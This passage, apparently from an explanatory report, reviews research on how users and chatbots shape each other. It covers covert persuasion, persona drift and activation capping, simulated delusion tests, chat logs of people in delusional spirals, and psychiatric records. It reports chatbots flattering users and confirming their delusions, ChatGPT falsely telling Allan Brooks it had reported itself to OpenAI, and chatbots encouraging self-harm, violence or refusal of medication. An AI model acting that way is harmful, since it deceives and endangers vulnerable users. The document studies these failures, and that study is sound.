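The fading of the effect over time probably matters too. About a quarter of those surveyed had raised a relevant subject with the chatbot within a day of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the figure for the whole group. This is only suggestive, because they chose to raise the subject and so were not a random selection.

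The open conversation also had an advantage because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open effect lasted. If 40 percent of it lasted a month, as in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the open effect would still be 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the covert effect.

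The most plausible explanation for the rest of the gap is how briefly basic income came up in the covert conversations. The sentences that named it came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A passing remark has little room for the evidence that seems to make chatbots persuasive, and the user may not stop to think about it. However, the researchers did not test this explanation by varying the length at random. Suspicion is a poor explanation, because people found the open chatbot far more biased than the covert one but still changed their views much more after talking to it.

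A determined company might change people's views more than this experiment did. The researchers deliberately gave the models a restrained instruction and did not train them to persuade, and participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. But participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and their views would probably have shifted less on a more divisive issue. Arguing harder or more often would also make a campaign easier to detect, since outsiders could send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers became more political.

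## How users' words change the chatbot's replies

In most persuasion experiments, researchers decide what the chatbot should argue and measure how much people's views change. But users also influence the chatbot. The same model can reply quite differently when a user expects kindness, argues stubbornly or describes distress, and the user may mistake those replies for the chatbot's independent judgement.

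### Expectations about a chatbot's motives

Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says* describes an experiment published in 2023 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab. They asked about 300 people to talk to a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes and judge it as a mental health companion. Beforehand, they told one group that the program had no motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell them something. Half of the participants used GPT-3 and half used ELIZA, a keyword program from 1966. The researchers did not change either program to match what they had told people.

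People who had heard that the chatbot was caring rated its mental health advice more highly. MIT News reports that people who believed the chatbot cared also wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. Suspicion had the opposite effect, and the differences grew as the conversations went on. The higher ratings may therefore reflect more positive replies as well as a placebo effect, in which the same words seem kinder to someone who expects kindness.

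The abstract of MIT Media Lab's *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* reports that the effects were stronger for the more sophisticated model. ELIZA showed none, according to Scientific American. This makes sense because ELIZA followed fixed rules, while GPT-3 continued a conversation in the tone it was given.

Post-training now gives chatbots a more consistent manner than GPT-3 had, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much a user's tone matters today. The MIT researchers did not determine whether expectations have lasting effects. Later trials lasting several weeks varied the chatbot's voice, friendliness or memory, but not what people heard about its motives. Other researchers have since studied whether users can change the position a chatbot defends, or its whole character.

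### Who gives way in an argument

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both sides of debates between people and a chatbot. They gave each of 266 American adults one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. A second group debated GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposite side, for at least ten minutes. The third debated a personalised version that also received the person's age, education, occupation, self-description and opening argument.

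A model has no opinion that carries over from one chat to the next, so the researchers had to define its stance. Its starting stance was the position they had assigned. To measure its final stance, they gave GPT-4o the conversation after the debate and asked it to rate its agreement with the proposition and write an argument for its rating. Two researchers and a second model checked a sample of these arguments. The rating therefore measures what the chatbot would say at the end of that conversation, and a conversation with the next user would start from the assigned position again.

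The table gives average changes in either direction, and the average distance between the person and the chatbot, on a five-point scale.

| | Fixed statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the person's opinion | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Change in the chatbot's stance | none | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Distance before the debate | – | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Distance after the debate | – | 1.71 | 1.65 |

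Jiang and colleagues conclude that people barely changed their positions while the chatbot changed its own a good deal, usually towards neutrality rather than all the way to the user's side. In 133 of the 166 debates, the person and the chatbot moved closer together without swapping positions. The chatbot moved further in 89 of these and the person in 36.

People probably moved more than this conclusion suggests. The study did not detect a larger change in their opinions than in those of people who read the fixed statement, but its measure ignores direction, so someone who moves away from a text's position counts as much as someone who moves towards it. With the standard chatbot, the distance between people's opinions and the chatbot's shrank by 1.75 points. The chatbot's own movement can explain at most 1.19 of those points, so people must have moved towards it by at least 0.56 points on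 average, which is quite a lot on a five-point scale.

The chatbot's movement is also hard to interpret. It started near one end of the scale, where almost any change would bring it closer to the user. Some of the positions it had to defend may have differed from its usual answers, so it could have drifted back towards those answers whatever the user wrote. A debate in which the user offered no real arguments would have shown how much of the movement came from persuasion.

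The paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that personal stories were the most likely to trigger shifts in both the chatbot and users. The chatbot shifted after 41 percent of messages containing a logical argument, and after 40 percent of those containing a personal story or an emotional appeal. People shifted most often, 83 percent of the time, when the chatbot asked them about sources or organisations, for instance what they would want from an independent body that checked ages online. But that figure covers only the 73 people who reported a change of opinion, so it is weak evidence of how well such questions work in general.

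### Why a concession can mislead

People reasonably take an opponent's concession as a sign that their argument is good, but the sign is weaker the more often the opponent concedes to bad arguments. Suppose a colleague concedes to 80 percent of good arguments and 20 percent of bad ones. If your argument had an even chance of being good, her concession raises that chance to 80 percent. If a chatbot concedes to 80 percent of good arguments and 70 percent of bad ones, its concession raises the chance only to 53 percent. Someone who gives both concessions the same weight will become too confident in their argument, and may find the chatbot's concession especially impressive because it began by disagreeing.

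In Jiang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o shifted about equally often after logic and after appeals to emotion. That is not reassuring, though an emotional message can also contain a good point, and the study did not test whether GPT-4o conceded less to bad arguments.

Users noticed some of the convergence. With the standard chatbot, they reported that the two sides had become about 2.3 points more similar on a nine-point scale, while the measured change was equivalent to roughly 3.5 points. On average, they rated the chatbot's sycophancy near the middle of the scale, and rated the personalised version no higher than the standard one, although the personalised version had moved further.

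Some models are harder to influence than others. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. Claude Haiku mostly kept its own style and pulled its partners towards it, whereas GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The debates were only between models, so the ranking might differ with real users.

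### How researchers found the assistant's character

A user can also change a chatbot's manner without arguing. During a conversation, a model can gradually drift away from its trained assistant character, which is called persona drift. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to track this drift inside three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), whose parameters anyone can download.

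The researchers had each of three models play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and an oracle, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. For every character, they averaged the model's activations over its replies to get one list of numbers. They then found the direction along which these lists differed most. In all three models, consultants and reviewers were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures were at the other. The models' ordinary assistant character was very close to the consultants' end.

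The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations as the ordinary assistant minus its average across all the characters. A reply's position on the axis shows how assistant-like the model is. The researchers also used the axis as a steering vector, like the one for friendliness, to test whether it affects behaviour. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant's end and told it to act as a software debugger, it replied as a person named Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. Pushing further produced mystical or theatrical prose.

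Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training. Adding it to models that had only been pre-trained made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose. This fits the theory by Marks and colleagues that post-training selects the assistant from characters the model has already learned.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tracked how the position changes during a conversation by having other language models play users. They ran 100 chats of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the assistant's end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical conversations about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user.

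Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability were among the strongest causes of drift away from the model's assistant character. So were demands that the model describe its own experience or stop hedging about it, and requests to write in a particular author's voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model in its assistant character.

A model's drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's own momentum. The meaning of that message predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of inside information, and practical questions gradually brought it back to its usual character. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently given unethical information before. The latest message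 is not independent of the earlier ones, however, because what a user writes depends on the replies so far.

In a conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen at first denied being aware in the way a person is. The simulated user kept pressing, and when the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality", and called the user a pioneer. In another conversation, a user withdrew from everyone else, and Qwen promised to stay forever and never ask them to change that. Llama missed the signs of a suicidal crisis and encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

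A chatbot can leave the assistant's character without doing harm, and someone writing a ghost story may want it to. Angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, but the demon gives more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, between 0.39 and 0.52, between distance from the assistant and harmful answers to the next question, though replies near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful.

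### Limiting the drift

The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis. It replaces h, the activations at one layer, with h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0), where v is the axis scaled to length one, the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5, activations at position 7 stay unchanged, while activations at position 3 have 2v added, which moves them to 5. The researchers applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

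Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the harmful replies came from prompts that told the model to play a dangerous character, so the figure does not measure how well capping prevents drift in ordinary conversations. None of the four tests covered fiction, which a model might write worse if it can't leave its assistant character.

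The researchers tested capping on ordinary drift by replaying the conversations about consciousness, isolation and suicidal distress. With capping, Qwen discussed consciousness more cautiously and suggested contact with other people, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress. The results are encouraging, but they come from only three conversations, and the replays reused the original user's messages. A real person would probably have responded differently to the more careful replies.

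The models were also much less capable than the leading ones, and the researchers disabled Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. Companies have access to their own models' activations, so they could apply capping, but this work doesn't show whether those models drift as much.

### Distress and delusion over sixteen turns

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and four open ones. They created 30 fictional people based on 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Some believed that an AI was sentient or godlike, some depended on one emotionally, and some thought they had received a spiritual mission. A language model played each person for 16 turns, as the person's distress rose from none to a final stage that involved self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm others.

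Each of these conversations had a matching one in which the same person went through the same stages of distress without the false belief. A chatbot that handles distress badly in general would do badly in both, so the comparison isolates the effect of the delusion. Another model graded every reply, and its safety ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5 percent of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41 percent, and the three smaller open models in between 53 and 61 percent. Commercial training may explain much of this gap, but two of the four open models date from 2024, so their age could also matter. Claude was safe partly because it was less warm, and it dismissed users' feelings more than GPT-5.5 did.

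The delusion also affected whether chatbots told people to seek help. In the final four turns, OLMo-3-7B did so at least once in 66 percent of conversations without a delusion but only 22 percent of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the share fell from 37 to 11 percent. But GPT-5.5, Claude and Llama-3.3-70B suggested seeking help more often when the person was delusional.

A failure to detect distress does not seem to explain the difference. When asked to assess the user's distress before replying, the models rated it as moderate in at least 88 percent of the final turns, with or without a delusion. The weaker models still failed to act on the distress they had identified. However, they may not have assessed distress at all when replying normally.

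Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from accepting the user's premises. Each time a chatbot goes along with a claim, such as that pain has a sacred purpose, it becomes harder for it to treat the next claim as a warning sign. They call this buildup "narrative debt". In delusional conversations, longer runs of accepted premises went with fewer suggestions to seek help (a correlation of −0.44), while in the matching conversations they went with slightly more (+0.26). Sustained emotional validation went with fewer such suggestions in both, so it can't explain the difference. The correlations may not be causal, though, because a model that handles delusions badly would probably both accept more premises and suggest help less often.

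Asking the four open models to assess distress before replying made them less likely to enable harm, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the user was delusional. The only method that clearly reduced confirmation of delusions had the model first assess whether the user was delusional and then write itself a recommendation for how to respond. But that assessment was unreliable. OLMo missed 80 percent of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 percent of turns from people who were distressed but not delusional.

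### Why single-message tests miss these effects

A single-message test starts with an empty conversation, so the chatbot has no earlier concessions to stay consistent with. If a chatbot has agreed for ten turns that a user is a prophet, it may answer the eleventh message very differently than if that message had opened the conversation.

Small failure rates also add up. If each reply had a 5 percent chance of confirming a delusion, independently of the others, 56 percent of 16-turn conversations would contain at least one such reply (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share. Still, a failure rate that seems low for one message may be too high for someone who chats every evening.

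Testers can still learn a lot from a single message if they choose the right one. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message strongly predicts a model's position on the axis, so some of the messages that cause drift might do so without the earlier conversation. Such messages are hard to think of in advance because people often write them only when prompted by many earlier replies. Researchers could measure the effect of the earlier conversation directly by sending the same final message with and without it, which Aquilina and colleagues did not do.

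Tests with simulated users have a different weakness. In *Lost in Delusion*, the simulated user's distress rose on a fixed schedule, so even an excellent reply could not have calmed them or led them to call a friend. The simulation shows how a user's growing delusion changes a chatbot's replies, but not how much those replies would deepen or relieve a real person's delusion. Researchers have begun to study that effect in real chat logs.

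## Delusional conversations: chat logs and medical records

Evidence about real delusions comes from the chat logs of people who had them and from the records of psychiatric patients. In the logs, users and chatbots develop false beliefs together, sometimes over thousands of messages. It is much harder to establish whether those people would have become deluded without a chatbot.

### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

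On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son. That night he asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they calculate more of its digits. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how this question led Brooks to believe he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the world's encryption.

Brooks said that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within 36 messages, it told him he had "pierced the veil". When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

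Over the next few days, his remarks grew into a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT guided him through running code he didn't understand, then told him the theory had broken modern cryptography. On 15 May he sent warnings to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, among others. Two days later, ChatGPT told him a security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking for unfamiliar faces when he took his son to school. By then he was chatting for more than ten hours a day, hardly eating and sleeping badly. The whole exchange took 300 hours and filled about 3,000 pages, according to Futurism.

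Brooks never entirely stopped doubting the discovery. On 13 May he asked whether it existed only inside a role-playing loop, and ChatGPT replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". When his brother told him he was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT argued that his brother was wrong. Brooks was also encouraged by four old friends, who were enthusiastic about screenshots he had sent them early on.

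Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini. It first replied that if the theory were viable, it would be the work of an almost unprecedented genius, which did not discourage him. On 24 May he asked more neutrally, in a new chat, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero and suggested that the other chatbot was mirroring its user's excitement. For half an hour Brooks copied each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT said that none of it was real. Gemini had not taken part in the weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, so the more neutral question probably explains most of the change in its answer.

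In its confession, ChatGPT made another false claim to Brooks, that it had reported itself to OpenAI staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that it had no means of doing so. He also ran OpenAI's safety tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The tools flagged 86 percent of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91 percent for flattering him as unique.

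OpenAI withdrew its flattering April update about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so he was probably using the restored version, which was also sycophantic. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to be addictive and deceptive. OpenAI told Milton that the case was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

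### What 19 people's chat logs contain

Brooks now works for the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The group supplied some of the logs for the first detailed study of such conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 users who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 message features, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to look for each one.

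About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21 percent of their messages, and all 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. One user began by asking the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters.

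Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. This figure overstates the problem because it includes messages in which the chatbot only summarised what the user had said, as a good listener might. In 37.5 percent of the messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, which is a clearer sign of sycophancy.

In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely both to write romantically and to keep going.

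The chatbots responded inconsistently when users were in crisis. Users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or directed the user to help after 56 percent of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10 percent. One of the 19 users died by suicide. In 82 messages, users talked about harming others. The chatbots discouraged violence after 17 percent of these messages and encouraged it after a third.

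### How reliable the labels are

These counts show what users and chatbots wrote, but not who influenced whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied that question with nearly the same collection, 390,447 messages from 19 people, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence.

A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, which the researchers defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical statements did not count. The model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as delusional.

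The researchers checked a sample of the labels against the majority view of three human raters. When the model labelled a user's message delusional, the majority agreed 67 percent of the time, so about a third of those labels were probably wrong. The model identified 80 percent of the user messages that the majority considered delusional. It did slightly better on chatbot messages, at 75 and 82 percent. The raters often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 for users' messages and 0.60 for chatbots'.

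The labels also describe what someone wrote, which may differ from what they believed. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that persists despite conflicting evidence. Brooks kept asking for evidence and gave up his theory soon after he got some, so his belief might not have met that definition, although many of his messages would have received the label.

The labelling model received each message along with the three before it. This context helps it label short or ambiguous messages, but could also make the user and chatbot seem to influence each other more than they did. If a chatbot has just announced a scientific breakthrough and the user writes "OK, what next?", the model may label the user's message delusional because of what the chatbot wrote.

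### Four pathways of influence

Mehta and colleagues built a statistical model with four pathways of influence: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and each to their own later messages. In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades by a constant fraction with each turn.

On each pathway, the accumulated influence z changes from turn to turn as z_new = e^(−λ) × (z_old + u), where u is the number of new delusional messages from the influencing side and λ is the rate of fading. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of turns for half the influence to fade, counting only turns by whoever is being influenced. Multiplying z by the pathway's strength gives the effect on the log-odds of a delusional message. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

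The first two columns of figures are the published averages. The last three are calculated from them and show how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that each of the next three messages on that pathway is delusional.

| Pathway | Strength | Half-life, in turns | Next message | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
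| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The user's effect on the chatbot is strong but brief. Nearly four fifths of it fades before the chatbot's next reply, so it is less extreme than a strength of 5.68 suggests. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out weaker and lasts longer, though most of it is gone after two turns.

Over all later turns, one delusional message from a user affects the chatbot more than one from the chatbot affects the user. But the chatbots' accumulated influence on users was somewhat higher on average than the users' influence on chatbots (0.38 compared with 0.24 on the log-odds scale), largely because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often. The margins of error on the two averages overlap, so the users' accumulated influence could be the larger one.

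The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest, averaging 1.09. In the model, a typical chatbot has about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply when the conversation has contained no delusional messages. That chance rises to 17 percent after one delusional reply, 29 percent after two in a row, and just over 40 percent after three, because the effect of each reply adds to what remains of the earlier ones. If the user also sends a delusional message at that point, the chance rises to about 71 percent.

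The influence fades slowly. If the user's messages stayed sensible and the chatbot followed its three delusional replies with three sound ones, the chance of a delusional reply next would still be about 17 percent, the same as after a single delusional reply.

This pattern makes sense for software that continues from everything in the conversation, including its own mistakes. It also fits a remark by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, reported in Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). She said that in long conversations chatbots can have difficulty recognising that what they are saying has become absurd and correcting course. Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

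Some of this self-influence may come from the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for the next chapter of a prophecy, and then for another, may never write a message that is labelled delusional. In the statistical model, the whole run of delusional replies would then count as the chatbot's influence on itself. This could help explain why Lu and colleagues, who predicted persona drift from the full meaning of users' messages, found that the user's latest message mattered more than the chatbot's own momentum.

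### What the order of messages can show

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users, Mehta and colleagues refitted the model without the pathway from chatbot to user. The reduced model predicted the users' messages significantly worse. The chatbots' messages therefore helped to predict what users wrote, even after accounting for the users' own earlier messages.

Statisticians call this Granger causality, but the test doesn't establish that one thing causes another. A falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it. Similarly, someone who has gone two nights without sleep may write increasingly strange but ambiguous messages. If the chatbot explicitly states the idea behind them and the user does the same an hour later, the chatbot's message helps predict the user's, but the lack of sleep could have led to both.

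The result counts against the idea that chatbots only echo their users, because an echo would add nothing to the prediction. But with this many messages, the improvement could be statistically significant and still small, and the labelling problem could have produced some of it. Only an experiment that varied the chatbot's replies could establish causation, and the researchers point out that encouraging long delusional episodes would be unethical.

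The statistical model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. But people keep their beliefs between chats, and ChatGPT's memory feature can carry over details, so the model probably misses some influence that lasts for days.

The sample limits what either paper can show. The 19 people volunteered or had relatives who did, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of people who received similar replies and were unaffected by them. It can show how a delusional conversation develops in people who reported harm, but not how often an ordinary conversation becomes delusional.

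### Cause, aggravation or content

People have long built new technology into their delusions. Psychiatrists have met patients who believed the radio or television was sending them messages, but they don't conclude that broadcasting made those patients ill. Chatbots might likewise supply only the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. But they might also worsen an illness that has already begun, or cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

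Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) found evidence on both sides in a single patient. She was a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking). After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. It first replied that it could not replace him or download his consciousness. As she kept asking through a second sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". Doctors admitted her to hospital hours later, and she recovered with medication within a week.

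Three months later, after she had stopped taking the antipsychotic drug, resumed her prescribed stimulant and again slept little, the belief about her brother returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and her delusions came back largely without its encouragement. This suggests she might also have become ill the first time without a chatbot. But Pierre and colleagues also argue that the chatbot's part in the first episode went beyond that of a radio or television, because it replied to her and helped to develop the belief.

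*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party. He slept about five hours in six nights and spent long periods talking to GPT-4o. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also gave him some sensible advice, including to sleep enough and not to leave his job without a plan.

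The drugs are the more likely cause of his illness, and Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative. But a chatbot can do harm without causing or deepening a delusion. This one discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the medication. Doctors then detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He recovered over the following weeks and later wrote that "psychosis made me vulnerable, and technology amplified that vulnerability".

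In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a cycle in which a vulnerable user confides more and more in a chatbot that keeps agreeing. They consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots heavily, which then worsens their condition. Early mania, for example, can bring sleeplessness, racing thoughts and a wish to talk, and a chatbot is available at any hour.

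In theory, conversations with an agreeable chatbot could make even a perfectly logical user certain of something false, but this does not show how often that happens to real people. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence so far cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The review is right that this is unproven, but the chat logs make it look likely that the chatbot contributed in some cases, since they show it answering the patient's own doubts with reassurance. The evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis seems stronger than the evidence that they cause it, because most of the published patients had at least one other plausible reason to fall ill.

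### Hospital records in Tennessee and Denmark

Medical records avoid some of the problems of volunteer samples. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), published in JAMA Psychiatry in October, draws on the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers searched for patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and whose notes mentioned AI, then read those notes.

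This left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. The first group made up about 1 in 7,700 of everyone who received mental health care there.

Of those 28 patients, 17 (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the patients whose use was harmless and 29 percent of those with delusions about AI alone. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference may also arise because doctors are more likely to ask about chatbots and record the answer when they are trying to explain a new illness than when a patient has had schizophrenia for years.

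People who have a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 24 had previously received outpatient psychiatric treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in six. In only three cases did it seem to have triggered new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The researchers based these judgements on doctors' notes rather than chat logs, and used a rating system that has not been clinically validated.

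Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared in the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This fits what else is known about that model, but the later period also made up more than half of the study, and many more people were using chatbots by then.

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, 11 of them through delusions. Another 32 had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down. The university also stresses that the study does not prove a causal link.

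Østergaard is probably right that many cases are missing from the records, since doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. But the records can also contain false cases, in which a doctor or relative blamed a chatbot for an illness that was already getting worse. The number of notes that mention chatbots is growing, but this may be because more patients are coming to harm, or because more patients are using chatbots and more staff are asking about them.

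### Signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

The best-known estimate covers a far larger group, ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.07 percent of these users, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million, so the estimate would amount to about 560,000 people a week. Bergson and colleagues still cited the estimate a year later.

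The company warned that the figure could change materially as its methods improved, and that finding such rare conversations means accepting some false alarms.

Even an accurate count of users with psychotic or manic symptoms would not show how many people ChatGPT had made ill. Suppose that 1 in 500 adults has such symptoms in a given week and that these people use ChatGPT as much as everyone else. ChatGPT would then have 1.6 million users with symptoms, even if it had caused none of them. OpenAI would detect fewer, since many of these users might show no symptoms in their chats. But its estimate would look the same if ChatGPT had caused or worsened tens of thousands of the cases included in it.

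Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013 percent is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, link a worsening psychosis to a chatbot. OpenAI's figure is the share of all users who show possible signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause. The two figures have little in common, although Bergson and colleagues say they converge.

OpenAI has evidence that a chatbot's replies to such users can improve. In automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version. Clinicians found 39 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new version than from GPT-4o on similar conversations, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the sensitive subjects they rated.

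These results measure only the replies, not their effects on users. If OpenAI tracked signs of psychosis for several weeks during its A/B tests, it could estimate whether safer replies lead to fewer or shorter episodes. This would not deliberately expose anyone to a more dangerous chatbot than the one already in use.

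## A mathematical model of how agreement leads to false certainty

A mathematical model can test whether agreement alone is enough to make someone certain of a falsehood, because it leaves out other influences on the user, such as tiredness, loneliness and vanity. Patients' records can't separate the effect of agreement from these influences.

In February 2026, Kartik Chandra, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Joshua Tenenbaum published a mathematical model of how a chatbot's agreement can lead to false certainty. The simulated user reasons correctly from whatever she thinks she has learned, but in the basic version she doesn't consider that the chatbot might choose its replies to please her. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) repeated their simulations and added a second person, whom the user talks to afterwards.

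### Twelve steps to certainty

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow when beliefs are written as odds. A belief of 50 percent means odds of 1 to 1, and 75 percent means 3 to 1. To update, you multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

Suppose Nadia wonders whether her employer is secretly planning to close her office. It isn't, but she has no idea, so she starts at 50 percent. Each fact she might hear, such as a cancelled order or a new lease, is weak evidence. In the model, a fact points towards a planned closure with probability 3/5 if there is a plan and 2/5 if there isn't. Hearing such a fact therefore multiplies her odds that a closure is planned by 1.5, and hearing a fact that points the other way divides them by 1.5.

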